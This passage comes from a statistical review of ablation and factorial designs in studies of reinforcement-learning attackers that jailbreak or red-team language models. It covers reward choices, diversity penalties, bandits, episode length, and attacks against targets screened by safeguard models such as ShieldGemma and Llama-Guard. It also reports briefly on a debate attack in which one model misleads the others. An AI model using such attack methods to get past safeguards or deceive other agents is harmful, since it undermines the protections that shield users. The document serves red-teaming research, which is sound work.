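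Tan and colleagues don't say how many times they trained each version. If they trained each one once, a gap between two versions has to exceed about 2.8 seed standard deviations to be significant. Turning this around gives the largest seed standard deviation at which each gap would still count:

| Change | Loss of diversity | Largest seed standard deviation at which the loss is significant |
|---|---|---|
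| Remove the penalty, with the loop | 0.074 | 0.027 |
| Remove the penalty, without the loop | 0.152 | 0.055 |
| Remove the loop, with the penalty | 0.432 | 0.156 |
| Remove the loop, without the penalty | 0.510 | 0.184 |

Beutel and colleagues report spreads of 0.01 to 0.04 for overall diversity and 0.04 to 0.15 for style diversity. Their scores use a different scale, so the comparison is only a rough guide. The loss of 0.074 from removing the penalty could well be seed noise. The losses from removing the loop would be significant even with a spread of 0.15, so the loop very probably matters.

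The penalty also has an advantage in this test because it penalizes the same two kinds of similarity that the diversity score measures. An attacker trained to lower those similarities should score well even if its prompts aren't more varied in any other way. A gain of only 0.074 is therefore weak support for keeping the penalty alongside the loop.

The loop result is strong, but removing the loop stops both the defender and the judge from learning. With the loop, the attacker might stay varied because the defender keeps changing, or because an improving judge stops rewarding the same trick. Another arm with a learning defender and a fixed judge would help distinguish these explanations.

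Tan and colleagues also compared the attackers' entropy, a measure of randomness in their choice of words. They recorded it at steps 201 to 400 without the loop and at steps 601 to 800 with it. Entropy tends to fall during training, so measuring later should lower the entropy recorded with the loop. The attacker with both parts still had the highest entropy.

The effect of a component on the success rate can depend heavily on the target. Against Nemotron, each component appears to reduce success, and the attacker with neither does best of the four. Against Llama, that attacker almost never succeeds, and the one with both components does best. A paper that tested only one of these targets could have reported that the components help or that they hurt, depending on the target it used.

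Not all of the Llama differences are meaningful, though. If the team scored 1,000 attacks per version, as it did for diversity, the gap between 6.6% and 6.0% is smaller than the error from sampling attacks.

### RedTopic's term in other methods

RedTopic, a method from Ding and colleagues, rewards topic diversity, measured with embeddings from a safety classifier. In a more unusual test, they added this reward to two rival methods, DiveR-CT and CALM. DiveR-CT extends the curiosity method by adjusting the reward weights automatically, and CALM adds a bonus for exploring less familiar words.

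The combined score in the table is the success rate multiplied by the average topic diversity of the successful attacks. All the attacks targeted GPT-4o.

| Method | Success rate | Topic diversity (× 100) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiveR-CT | 79.9% | 1.69 | 1.35 |
| DiveR-CT with the topic term | 48.1% | 4.81 | 2.31 |
| CALM | 82.7% | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| CALM with the topic term | 51.8% | 3.64 | 1.88 |
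| RedTopic | 23.6% | 13.59 | 3.23 |

Adding RedTopic's topic term to two earlier methods raised the combined score by 0.96 in DiveR-CT and 1.00 in CALM. This is better evidence that the term would help in other methods than removing it from RedTopic, which would show only that RedTopic needs it. Ding and colleagues chose RedTopic's other rewards and settings to work with the term, so the attacker might do badly without it simply because the remaining parts no longer fit together. Nobody had tuned DiveR-CT or CALM to the term, since both existed before it. The DiveR-CT result is the more independent of the two, because three of RedTopic's authors also worked on CALM.

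The additions also make the comparison with RedTopic fairer. Ding and colleagues wanted to know whether their method's advantage came only from rewarding the quantity that the score measures. About half of the advantage did, since adding the topic term closes 51% of the gap between DiveR-CT and RedTopic and 43% of the gap between CALM and RedTopic. RedTopic still leads the improved DiveR-CT by 40%, a comparison that removing a component from RedTopic alone could not have provided.

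The paper attributes the remaining lead to RedTopic's way of combining rewards and to its training algorithm, a version of PPO that handles several rewards separately. But in another of the paper's ablations, replacing the algorithm with ordinary PPO changed the combined score from 3.23 to 3.22, so the algorithm doesn't seem to improve the average result.

The context given to the attacker had a much larger effect. RedTopic starts from everyday situations and rewards attacks that draw replies related to them. Replacing these situations with general harmful topics lowered the score to 1.89, and removing that reward lowered it to 1.72. Both scores are below the improved DiveR-CT's 2.31, so the context alone might account for RedTopic's lead.

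The new algorithm may make training more consistent. The spread in success rate was 7.7 points with it and 15.9 points with ordinary PPO. But the paper doesn't state how many runs it used, and with five or fewer per arm, a roughly twofold difference in spread could easily be due to chance.

Ding and colleagues don't report how much the combined score varied between runs. If RedTopic's success and diversity varied independently, the score would have a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is larger than RedTopic's lead of 0.92 over the improved DiveR-CT. The actual standard deviation is probably smaller, because runs with more success may well have less diversity. Ding and colleagues gave the topic term the same weight as the rivals' existing diversity terms. Tuning that weight for each rival might have narrowed the gap further.

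### Why researchers train so few attackers

The most likely reason for so few runs is the computing time they take. Ziakas and colleagues trained attackers with three kinds of reward on a single high-end graphics processor. Training took 24 hours when a safety classifier scored the attacker's prompts, 42 hours when it scored the target's replies and 40 hours when it scored both. One run of each takes 106 hours, so 16 runs of each would take about 71 days.

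Testing the attacker takes far less compute than training it. In this comparison, testing meant generating 20 prompts for each of 200 behaviours and scoring the target's replies, without updating the attacker's weights.

One run was enough to show that scoring only the prompts saves a lot of time, but not that it produces a better attacker. Against a Qwen model, the attacker trained with the prompt-only reward succeeded on 82.0% of 200 behaviours, compared with 77.5% for the combined reward. The standard error of that difference is about 4 points, before counting any variation between seeds.

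Other methods need more equipment. Each AdvGRPO run used four such processors and got its rewards from GPT-4.1, a commercial model. Padmakumar and colleagues lacked the computing power to find out why one of their attackers collapsed. Expecting 40 runs per arm from teams in this position would be unreasonable.

With the same computing time, a team can do more training runs by using smaller models or making each run shorter. Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, as both attacker and target in their ablation. Results at that size might not hold for larger models, and shorter runs may miss effects that appear late in training.

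Testing fewer components would also give more precise estimates. Bullwinkel and colleagues used 12 runs to test three removals. With the same number of runs, they could have tested one removal with six runs per arm. If the standard deviation across seeds were 5 points, this would have narrowed the 95% interval from about ±11 points to ±6, but they would have learned nothing about the other two components.

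Researchers may also intend an ablation only as a check that no part of their method is useless. That is a reasonable aim, and readers shouldn't judge such an ablation as an attempt at precise measurement. But a few runs can reveal a harmful part more reliably than a useless one. If removing a reward raised an attacker's success rate by 30 points, even one run per arm would give researchers good reason to investigate. A part that does nothing, however, will appear to help about half the time, whether each arm has one run or three.

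A useless part may not matter much to a team that only wants a strong attacker. It matters more to others who copy the method, because they also take on the part's settings and computing time. For example, scoring the target's replies instead of the attacker's prompts added 18 hours to each of Ziakas and colleagues' runs.

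## Factorial experiments and the size of interactions

If two parts of an attacker overlap, removing them one at a time makes both look weak, even if removing both would ruin the attacker. To distinguish this from a case where neither part does anything, researchers need at least one more arm, with both parts removed. A full factorial design includes that arm.

### Two parts that overlap

Ziakas and colleagues tested all four combinations of Red-Bandit with and without its two main parts. These are the reinforcement learning that trains its ten attackers and the bandit, a rule for choosing between their styles. When the team removed the bandit, they chose styles uniformly at random. To replace the trained attackers, they gave an untrained model the style as an instruction. Each combination had one try per behaviour against Llama 3.1 8B.

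| | Random style | Style chosen by the bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained attackers | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The bandit adds 12.4 points to the untrained attacker but only 2.9 to the trained ones. Training adds 17.3 points with random styles and 7.8 with the bandit. Either way, the interaction is 58.7 − 50.9 − 55.8 + 38.5 = −9.5 points, so the credit each part gets depends on how one assigns it:

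| How credit is assigned | Bandit | Reinforcement learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each part from the full method | 2.9 | 7.8 | 10.7 |
| Add each part to the bare method | 12.4 | 17.3 | 29.7 |
| Average the two | 7.65 | 12.55 | 20.2 |

The full method scores 20.2 points higher than the bare one. The drops from removing each part add up to about half of that gain, while the gains from adding each part alone add up to about one and a half times it. Averaging the two figures for each part gives its main effect in a two-by-two design, and the main effects always add up to the total gain. However, the bandit's average of 7.65 points is not the gain from adding it to either attacker.

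The overlap makes sense if training mostly improves the weaker styles, because a bandit can only help when some styles work better than others. The bandit was about as selective with the trained attackers as with the untrained one, but its choices seem to have mattered less. On a scale where 1 means even use of all ten styles, it scored 0.67 with the trained attackers and 0.65 with the untrained one. Comparing each style's success rate with and without training would test this explanation.

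The four success rates are uncertain, and Ziakas and colleagues report no seeds, repeats or error bars. Two of the four arms involve no training, and the other two probably share a single set of ten trained attackers, since the bandit only operates at test time. The test set has 104 behaviours, so the percentages correspond to about 40, 53, 58 and 61 successes, and adding the bandit to the trained attackers gained three successes.

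If the four arms were independent, sampling of behaviours alone would give the interaction a standard error of 9.7 points and a 95% interval from about −29 to +10. Using the same behaviours in every arm probably narrows the interval a little. The effects of the two parts seem to overlap, but the data are also consistent with effects that add up. The data weakly support the team's conclusion that both parts "contribute substantially" to the full method.

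Testing these ten attackers more would help, and would require no further training. About 850 independent attempts per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 9.5 points. A second set of attackers might still produce a different result, because luck in training could create larger differences between styles, giving the bandit more to exploit.

### What a missing cell hides

In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) put five methods for training attackers into one codebase and tested several of the parts they share. Two of these were the KL penalty and LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. They used GPT-2 as the attacker, with three seeds per configuration, and concluded that both parts are "necessary".

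The written results cover three of the four combinations of LoRA and the penalty for the curiosity method. On a combined measure of toxicity and novelty, the method scored about the same with both parts as with LoRA alone, and far lower with neither. The text of the appendix gives no separate result for the penalty without LoRA, only the general statement that both parts improve performance across methods.

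Suppose the score is 0.4 with both parts, 0.4 with LoRA only and 0.1 with neither. These numbers are invented, but they follow the described pattern. The conclusion then depends on the missing cell:

| Score with the penalty only | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | LoRA does all the work and the penalty does nothing |
| 0.25 | LoRA always helps, and the penalty helps only without LoRA |
| 0.4 | Either part is enough, so neither is necessary |

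The penalty isn't necessary in any of these cases, because the method does just as well without it when LoRA is present. Whether LoRA is necessary depends on the missing number. The three described cells support only the claims that removing both parts does harm and that removing the penalty alone has little effect.

The last row is a real possibility, because training only a few added weights may keep the attacker close to its starting model, which the penalty is also meant to do. The penalty's coefficient was also just 0.001, so removing it was a small change. "Without LoRA" appears to mean training only the last two blocks of GPT-2, so the comparison is between two kinds of partial training and can't show what would happen if every weight were trained.

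The missing cell would have taken little effort to describe or run. Zheng and colleagues report that one experiment takes 30 to 60 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, so three seeds for one method on one task would take at most three hours.

A cell can also be missing because training failed there. The same team tried three batch sizes (how many attacks the attacker makes between rounds of updates) with three mini-batch sizes (how many of those attacks go into each update). They left out the smallest batch with the largest mini-batch because training was unstable. They report the omission, and it is reasonable for choosing settings. But the two settings may interact most in the omitted combination, and any average that skips it will make small batches and large mini-batches look more stable than they are.

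The team's comparison of whole methods is also an incomplete factorial. The methods differ in their novelty reward and in how they discourage gibberish. Some subtract a fixed penalty, while others use a constraint, adjusting the penalty's weight during training to keep gibberish below a threshold.

| | Fixed penalty | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| No novelty reward | Plain PPO | Not tested |
| Novelty of the whole prompt or reply | TDiv, curiosity method | DiveR-CT |
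| Novelty at each token | Not tested | CALM |

DiveR-CT did better than plain PPO and the curiosity method, and Zheng and colleagues conclude from this that the constraint is better. But DiveR-CT differs from plain PPO in two ways. It is closer to the curiosity method, but besides adding the constraint, it measures novelty differently, comparing each prompt only with its nearest neighbours among earlier prompts. Running the curiosity method with the constraint and no other change would show how much the constraint contributes.

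### How many runs a factorial takes

A full factorial has more arms than a one-at-a-time ablation, but it doesn't need more runs to estimate a main effect. Take N runs in total, k components and a seed standard deviation of s. In the factorial, half of all runs include a given component and half don't, so its main effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 runs each. The variance of that difference is

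s²/(N/2) + s²/(N/2) = 4s²/N

and it doesn't depend on k, because every run counts towards every component. A one-at-a-time design splits the runs between k + 1 arms and compares two of them, which gives a variance of 2(k + 1)s²/N. With three components that is twice as large, and with seven it is four times as large. Giving the full method extra runs helps somewhat. At the best ratio the variance is (√k + 1)²s²/N, or about 13s²/N for seven components, still more than three times the factorial's.

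For an effect of 5 points, a seed standard deviation of 5 points and 80% power, the totals are:

| Components | One at a time, equal arms | Full factorial |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 runs | 32 runs |
| 3 | 64 runs | 32 runs |
| 4 | 80 runs | 32 runs |
| 5 | 96 runs | 32 runs |

Clinical researchers use factorials for the same reason. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes IMPROVE-2, a trial that tested seven components of a treatment for depression. The trial needed 632 participants to detect a small effect of any one component, while seven separate trials of that size would have needed 4,424. It also used a 10% significance level instead of 5%, because when a trial is selecting components, discarding one that works can be a worse mistake than keeping one that doesn't. A team screening parts of an attacker could reasonably use the 10% level too, if it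 says so in advance.

Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. A two-way interaction combines four averages of N/4 runs each, so its variance is 16s²/N and its standard error is twice that of a main effect. In the example above, detecting an interaction of 5 points takes about 126 runs. With the 12 runs that Bullwinkel and colleagues used for their ablation, the standard error would be nearly 6 points even if all 12 went into a two-by-two design. Some studies define the interaction as half this quantity, which halves the standard error but also halves the effect, so detecting it takes just as many runs.

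A component's main effect is a different quantity from the loss caused by removing it from the full method. A factorial experiment estimates that loss directly from only two of its 2ᵏ cells, with a variance of 2ᵏ⁺¹s²/N. For three components, the variance is 16s²/N, compared with 8s²/N for the one-at-a-time design. The factorial is more efficient only if the researcher wants the main effect, or if interactions are small enough that the two quantities are about the same.

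The formulas also assume that results vary equally in every cell, which is doubtful for attackers. A combination that lacks several stabilising parts may collapse in some runs, and those collapses add noise to the estimated main effect of every component.

*Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?* calls the growth in the number of combinations the "fallacy of factorial design", because each added factor multiplies the replicates needed until the experiment becomes impractical. This is right if every combination needs its own replicates, but estimating main effects doesn't require that. The 32 runs in the table are enough for the main effects of five components, with one run per combination. With six or more components, even one run per combination is more than the main effects require, and researchers usually run only a fraction of the combinations.

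### Eight cells instead of sixteen

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, tested four aids for a coding agent that writes input files for a geophysics simulator. The aids were a search tool for the documentation, a set of notes, a checker the agent could call while working, and a gate that applied the same check before the agent could finish. They didn't train the agent or attack anything, but their design would also work for testing an attacker. A full factorial has 16 combinations of aids. The team ran eight of them, three times each, and scored the files from 0 to 1 by their similarity to a correct version.

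| Aids switched on | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 0.024 |
| Search, notes | 0.885 | 0.014 |
| Gate, notes | 0.919 | 0.004 |
| Checker, notes | 0.921 | 0.007 |
| Search, gate | 0.857 | 0.045 |
| Search, checker | 0.893 | 0.033 |
| Gate, checker | 0.917 | 0.004 |
| All four | 0.885 | 0.008 |

The eight cells are the combinations with an even number of aids. Each aid is on in four cells and off in four, and each pair of aids appears in all four of its combinations equally often. The main effect of search is the average of the four cells with search minus the average of the four without it, or −0.037. The other main effects are +0.011 for the checker, +0.008 for the notes and −0.008 for the gate. Pooling the standard deviations gives a standard error of about 0.009, so only the harm from search is distinguishable from noise.

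Running only half the cells causes aliasing, which means that the data can't separate certain effects. In every row of the table, search and gate are in the same state (both on or both off) exactly when checker and notes are. The average is 0.893 in the four rows where the states match and 0.904 in the other four, which corresponds to an interaction of about −0.02. This could be an interaction between search and gate, between checker and notes, or a combination of the two. The estimate is within the noise here, but if it had been large, the eight cells couldn't have shown which pair was responsible.

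Ho and colleagues chose a factorial design because a one-at-a-time ablation can't show, for example, that search and gate help only in combination. Their half-fraction can't identify that interaction either, but it does keep two-way interactions from distorting the main effects, which a smaller fraction wouldn't.

Statisticians grade fractional designs by their resolution. A design of resolution V doesn't mix any main effect or two-way interaction with another (Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler, 2025, *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*). The eight-cell design has resolution IV, so its main effects are free of two-way interactions, but the two-way interactions are mixed with each other in pairs. At resolution III, main effects are mixed with two-way interactions. Seven components fit into 8 cells at resolution III and 16 at resolution IV, but a standard design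 of resolution V needs 64.

All these designs depend on higher-order interactions being small. One extra cell can provide a rough check. Ho and colleagues also ran gate, checker and notes together, a combination outside the fraction. It scored 0.911, compared with the 0.923 predicted by adding up the main effects. The gap is smaller than its standard error of about 0.016, so this cell gives no reason to doubt that the effects add up.

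Shyamal and colleagues also studied a simpler way of choosing combinations, which is to include each component in each run at random. They prove that including each component with probability one half is close to optimal for estimating interactions of any limited order. A team with seven components could therefore toss a coin for each component before every training run. With only a few dozen runs, the combinations may be unbalanced, so a planned fraction is safer, but random inclusion is easy to extend when more computing time becomes available.

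A half-fraction of the three components would suit the ablation by Bullwinkel and colleagues particularly well. It has four arms, like their ablation, but each of the three reduced versions keeps only one component. With the same 12 runs, it would halve the variance of each main effect. It would also directly test whether training stays stable with only one component, which matters because removing any one component left training stable. The drawback is that the design has resolution III, so the main effect of the attacker's head start, for instance, would be inseparable from the interaction between reward normalisation and the length of the turns.

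### How large interactions tend to be

Complete two-by-two results for trained attackers are rare. Besides Red-Bandit and the co-training study by Tan and colleagues, *Persuasion from Within* (2026) reports a set. In its attack, one member of a group of language models uses a trained policy and a planning step to mislead the others during a debate. The other members answered correctly 61.0% of the time with neither component, 55.2% with planning only, 31.9% with the trained policy only and 25.4% with both.

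The table shows the gain from both parts in percentage points of success or of lost accuracy, except for Tan and colleagues, where it uses the diversity score multiplied by 100.

| Study | Parts | Gain from both | Sum of the two removals | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziakas and colleagues | Training, bandit | 20.2 | 10.7 | −9.5 |
| Tan and colleagues | Co-training loop, diversity penalty | 58.4 | 50.6 | −7.8 |
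| *Persuasion from Within* | Trained policy, planning | 35.6 | 36.3 | +0.7 |

With two components, the interaction equals the sum of the performance drops from removing each one, minus the total gain from having both. In the debate study, the interaction is close to zero, and the two parts seem to do separate jobs. The policy produces persuasive messages, and the planning step looks ahead. In the other two studies, the parts plausibly overlap. For example, a co-training loop and a diversity penalty both discourage repetition.

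Three cases are too few to show how common interactions are, and a small estimate doesn't show that the true interaction is small. If each accuracy in the debate study had a standard error of 2 points, the estimated interaction would have a standard error of 4 points. The two parts do interact when their effects are measured as ratios, because planning cuts the remaining accuracy by about 10% without the trained policy and by 20% with it.

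Beutel and colleagues tested a similarity reward and a goal-specific reward in their jailbreaking attacker, separately and together, with one run per configuration. The similarity reward improved diversity, but the goal-specific reward alone performed much like plain reinforcement learning. They explain the second result by saying that the attacker mostly learned to raise the moderation score, which was the other half of its success reward in this task. The goal-specific reward might therefore have shown an effect with a higher weight. They still consider it valuable for prompt injection, where they had no second signal of success. A component's measured effect can thus depend on a part the ablation never removed, in this case the moderation score.

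The most complete factorial among these studies comes from outside red-teaming. Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested four features of a system that answers questions from long documents: a completeness check on the finished answer, use of the table of contents, splitting the question into parts, and retrieving neighbouring passages. Chong ran all 16 combinations on 24 questions with each of two language models, and another model rated the answers from 1 to 5.

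| Feature | Added to the bare system | Removed from the full system | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | +0.71 | +0.24 | +0.39 |
| Table of contents | +0.29 | +0.05 | +0.18 |
| Splitting the question | +0.18 | +0.26 | +0.12 |
| Neighbouring passages | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Sum | 1.20 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

The full system scored 0.75 above the bare one. Chong concludes that an additive model describes the results well, although the first two columns suggest that the features overlap a great deal. Going by those columns, a removal ablation would have ranked splitting the question slightly above the completeness check. The one exception Chong notes is a possible overlap between the completeness check and the table of contents. The check added 0.51 without the table of contents and 0.27 with it. This interaction was the only one of 11 whose interval excluded zero. If none of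 the interactions were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would still be 43%.

Noise can explain most of the contradiction. Each entry in the first two columns compares two single cells, each with a standard error of about 0.1, while each main effect compares two averages of eight cells. Predicting all 16 cells from the main effects alone leaves errors of about 0.12, hardly more than the noise. A one-at-a-time ablation of this system would have misled mainly because it was imprecise, and the factorial design helped most by averaging. But every combination was tested on the same questions, so the true noise may be lower than 0.1, and an analysis that paired the answers by question might detect more interaction.

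The features' effects did seem to vary with the type of question. Splitting the question raised the score by 0.63 on one type but lowered it by 0.22 on the type designed to need splitting. These subgroup results are exploratory, but effects in attackers vary with the target in a closely similar way.

Retrieval features may also be easier to separate than parts of a training method. The features act at different stages of answering, and none of them changes the model. An attacker's reward terms all feed into the same weight updates, and an early change in what the attacker writes affects what it learns later. Near-additive results for a retrieval system are therefore only weak evidence that the effects of an attacker's components will be additive.

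Research on reinforcement learning gives more reason for caution. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) built more than 50 design choices into one framework and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated control tasks. They studied on-policy methods, such as PPO, which learn from data that the current version of the model generates. They note that many of these methods' design choices strongly affect performance, and an ablation of an attacker holds nearly all such choices fixed.

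Fifty choices with two options each allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, so even 250,000 agents cover few of them. Training that many GPT-2 attackers, at half an hour to an hour each, would take 14 to 29 years on one graphics card. Andrychowicz and colleagues provide a list of settings that might interact with an attacker's components, but a team can realistically test only the two or three it has most reason to suspect.

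### When one component at a time is enough

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends changing one factor at a time as a first step when there are many factors and little time, but warns that this approach can't detect interactions. Removing parts one at a time from the full method hides the value of parts that can replace each other, while adding them one at a time to the bare method hides the value of parts that work only in combination.

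Removal is also the right measurement when a team wants to know whether it can drop an expensive part from an attacker it has already built. The effect of dropping that part includes its interactions with the other parts, so they don't bias the answer, and the one-at-a-time design estimates this effect more precisely than a full factorial does. A main effect would average in combinations the team doesn't intend to use, such as Tan and colleagues' attacker with neither the loop nor the penalty, which wrote almost the same prompt every time.

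Some combinations also make no sense, and a factorial that includes them wastes runs. For example, normalising each reward separately does nothing if there is only one reward, and a bandit can't choose between styles if the attacker has just one.

One-at-a-time ablations give weaker evidence about how a component would work in another method, and they can't show what share of the total gain it accounts for. As Krishnamachari points out, a clean ablation measures a component's contribution on one benchmark and doesn't show that the components are independent.

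Adding just one more arm, with all the components removed, gives a rough check for interactions. If the losses from single removals add up to much less than the full attacker's gain over this arm, some components probably overlap, and if they add up to much more, some probably depend on each other. With three components, five runs per arm and a seed standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between the two totals has a standard error of about 6 points. Interactions of opposite sign can also cancel. When only two components look likely to overlap, such as a novelty reward and an entropy bonus, an arm that removes both completes a two-by-two factorial design for that pair. The other components can still be tested one at a time.

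## One component at a time, against four targets

Ablations that change one component at a time usually keep the target fixed, so they can't show whether a component would help against a different target. In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) tested each component against four targets. They took an existing attacker and changed its reward, set of actions, episode length and several other parts, one at a time.

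Unlike the attackers in earlier sections, the one in *When LLM Meets DRL* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to train only a small network that never writes text. At each step, the network picks one of five general ways to rewrite a prompt template, a separate helper model does the rewriting, and the target answers harmful requests placed in the new template. An episode is a fixed number of these steps, after which the attacker starts again from another template. No language model's weights change, so two GPUs were enough to run five seeds per arm. None of the six papers compared earlier reports more than three.

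The targets were open-weight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The team counted a reply as a success if it contained no refusal phrases and its embedding had a similarity of at least 0.7 to that of a reference answer. They did not use a model as a judge.

They also sent the harmful requests unmodified, a control that they say was missing from earlier work on this attacker. With the better reward for each target, the trained attacker's success rate was 10 to 47 points above this baseline. The four baseline rates match 11, 20, 13 and 31 successes out of 80, so each may come from as few as 80 replies. That makes the baselines imprecise and the smallest gain, 10 points on Llama 3B, uncertain.

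This baseline can show that the whole attack works, but not how much the learning adds, because the attacker also has hand-written templates and a helper model. An arm that picks its actions at random would separate the effect of the learning from the effect of those other parts. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes such an arm for a similar attacker. Against Qwen3 8B, random choices succeeded 64% of the time and the trained policy 96%.

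### Dense and sparse rewards

The main comparison is between a dense reward, which rises as the target's reply gets closer to the reference answer, and a sparse reward, which the attacker receives only when the reply passes the 0.7 threshold.

| Target | Unmodified requests | Sparse reward | Dense reward | Dense minus sparse, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% | +4.4 ± 9.1 |
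| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% | +3.8 ± 4.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% | −16.7 ± 9.2 |
| Tiny-aya | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% | −9.8 ± 7.4 |

The margins in the table come from Welch's test, using standard deviations calculated from the published intervals. Mohammedalamen and colleagues describe those as bootstrap intervals, which are too narrow with five runs. Based on the figures in Hesterberg (2014), *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, a bootstrap interval from five values is about 63% as wide as a t interval and misses the true mean about 15% of the time instead of 5%. The margins are corrected for this.

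The correction may be unnecessary, because the team may have calculated its intervals with a formula instead of a bootstrap. All twelve published intervals for success rates are almost exactly symmetrical, which would be unusual for a bootstrap of five results. Without the correction, the margins would be over a third smaller and the gain on Llama 3B would be significant. The gain on Llama 1B still wouldn't be, and the losses on Qwen and Tiny-aya are significant either way.

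Mohammedalamen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that dense rewards and long episodes are the "primary driver" of success. These results suggest the opposite about the dense reward, which lowered the success rate by an average of 4.6 points across the four targets, or 7.5 points if the two Llama models count as one family. It clearly reduced success on two targets, and those losses were much larger than the possible gains on the other two.

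For these four targets, the average has a margin of about ±3 points, so the loss is probably real. But the four effects differ so much that the margin grows to about ±17 points if we treat them as a sample of possible targets. The average is therefore a poor guide to the effect on a fifth model.

The table does establish that the dense reward's effect depends on the target. The effect was about 17 points better on the Llama models than on the other two, give or take about 6. Grouping the targets after seeing the results exaggerates this difference a little, but not enough to explain it. Tan and colleagues' co-training study had a similar reversal between its two targets, but didn't state the number of runs. The reversal here is much harder to attribute to luck because each arm had five seeds.

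Training on tasks with correct answers can also give results that depend on the model. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that techniques such as training on noisy rewards help mainly when a model is already good at the task, and fail on unfamiliar tasks where ordinary reinforcement learning can still succeed. Those experiments varied the model being trained, while the ones here varied the target and kept the attacker's design the same.

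### Why the better reward might change

The team suggests that sparse rewards do worse against targets that refuse more, because the attacker rarely earns a reward and so has little to learn from. This is plausible, but the baseline results don't fit it well. Qwen complied with only 16.3% of unmodified requests, fewer than Llama 3B and nearly as few as Llama 1B, yet the sparse reward had its highest success rate against Qwen. Qwen may refuse plain requests but still comply often once a template is added. The attacker's early success rate with templates would therefore test the idea better than the baseline does.

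Research on automated network defence supports part of the explanation. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) found that sparse rewards produced the best defenders on simulated networks of 2 to 50 machines, where agents could often reach the rewarded state. Dense rewards introduced bias and made training less reliable from run to run.

On reliability, the Amii results are the opposite. The dense reward varied less between seeds on all four targets, and the pooled standard deviation with the sparse reward was about 2.9 times as large. The difference holds whichever kind of interval the team used, because they used the same kind for both rewards. It is one of the clearest findings in the data, although the paper doesn't emphasize it.

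The difference in spread also affects which reward to choose. Against Llama 1B, the best of five attackers should succeed about 38% to 41% of the time with either reward, so the dense reward's higher average there matters mainly to a tester who can train only once.

### Two definitions of each reward

The comparison is harder to interpret because the main text and the appendix define the rewards differently. The main text defines the dense reward as the average similarity over the replies, and the sparse reward as either 0 or 1. The appendix defines the dense reward as the highest similarity among the replies, divided by the maximum episode length, and the sparse reward as the share of requests that succeed, which can fall between 0 and 1.

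Consider two invented attacks on ten requests, neither of which draws any refusal phrases, with a maximum episode length of five steps:

| Reward for one step | One reply at 0.9, nine at 0.3 | All ten replies at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, main text | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Dense, appendix | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Sparse, appendix | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The second attack is ten times as successful, but the appendix's dense reward gives the first a slightly higher score. If the code follows the appendix, the dense reward might have done badly on Qwen and Tiny-aya because it depends only on the best reply. The "sparse" reward would give partial credit and nearly match the success rate used to score the attackers. The experiment would then compare two optimisation targets more than two amounts of feedback.

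The code seems to match at least one part of the appendix's definition, the division by episode length. The paper describes one attack that earned a total reward of 0.47, although two of its steps had similarities of 0.78 and 0.93. Without the division, those two steps alone would have earned 1.71. The example doesn't show whether the code used the average or the highest similarity.

Attackers trained with the dense reward also scored lower on average similarity, even though that metric is closer to what the dense reward encourages. On Qwen they reached 0.57, compared with 0.65 for the sparse reward, and on Tiny-aya they reached 0.66, compared with 0.68.

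Researchers disagree about which rewards are dense. *When LLM Meets DRL* reports that its similarity reward beat a reward based on matching keywords, and credits it with "enabling a dense reward". Mohammedalamen and colleagues describe the same paper's reward as sparse. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, an attacker against Qwen3 8B succeeded 88% of the time when rewarded with a GPT-4 judge's score from 0 to 10, and 82% with a yes-or-no reward. This reverses the Amii result on a smaller Qwen model. Both results may be right, since the graded score here came from a judge instead of an embedding.

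### Rewards behind a safeguard

The best support for dense rewards comes from a second experiment, in which separate safeguard models screened both the attacker's prompts and the target's replies. The experiment used four safeguards from the ShieldGemma and Llama-Guard families. The dense reward performed best in every pairing of target and safeguard, including those with Qwen and Tiny-aya.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, since safeguards make successes rarer. But these runs also stopped at 10,000 steps because screening took so much extra computing time. A sparse reward may start more slowly and overtake the dense one later. The learning curves without safeguards could help separate these explanations by showing which reward was ahead on Qwen and Tiny-aya at 10,000 steps. If the dense reward led then and lost later, the shorter training could explain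 the reversal.

Since the results agree across pairings, the dense reward looks like the better choice for a tester with a safeguarded target and a budget of 10,000 steps, though it isn't clear that this would hold in longer training. The choice of safeguard also affects the results, since ShieldGemma generally blocked more attacks than Llama-Guard. Larger safeguards were not consistently better than smaller ones in the same family.

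### Episode length

The team tried episodes of 5, 10, 25 and 50 steps. Longer episodes helped against both Llama models, where five steps did worst, but five steps did best against Qwen. The curves for Tiny-aya nearly overlapped. When discussing these results, the team reasonably says that the best length may depend on the model, but they recommend long episodes in the paper's conclusion without that qualification.

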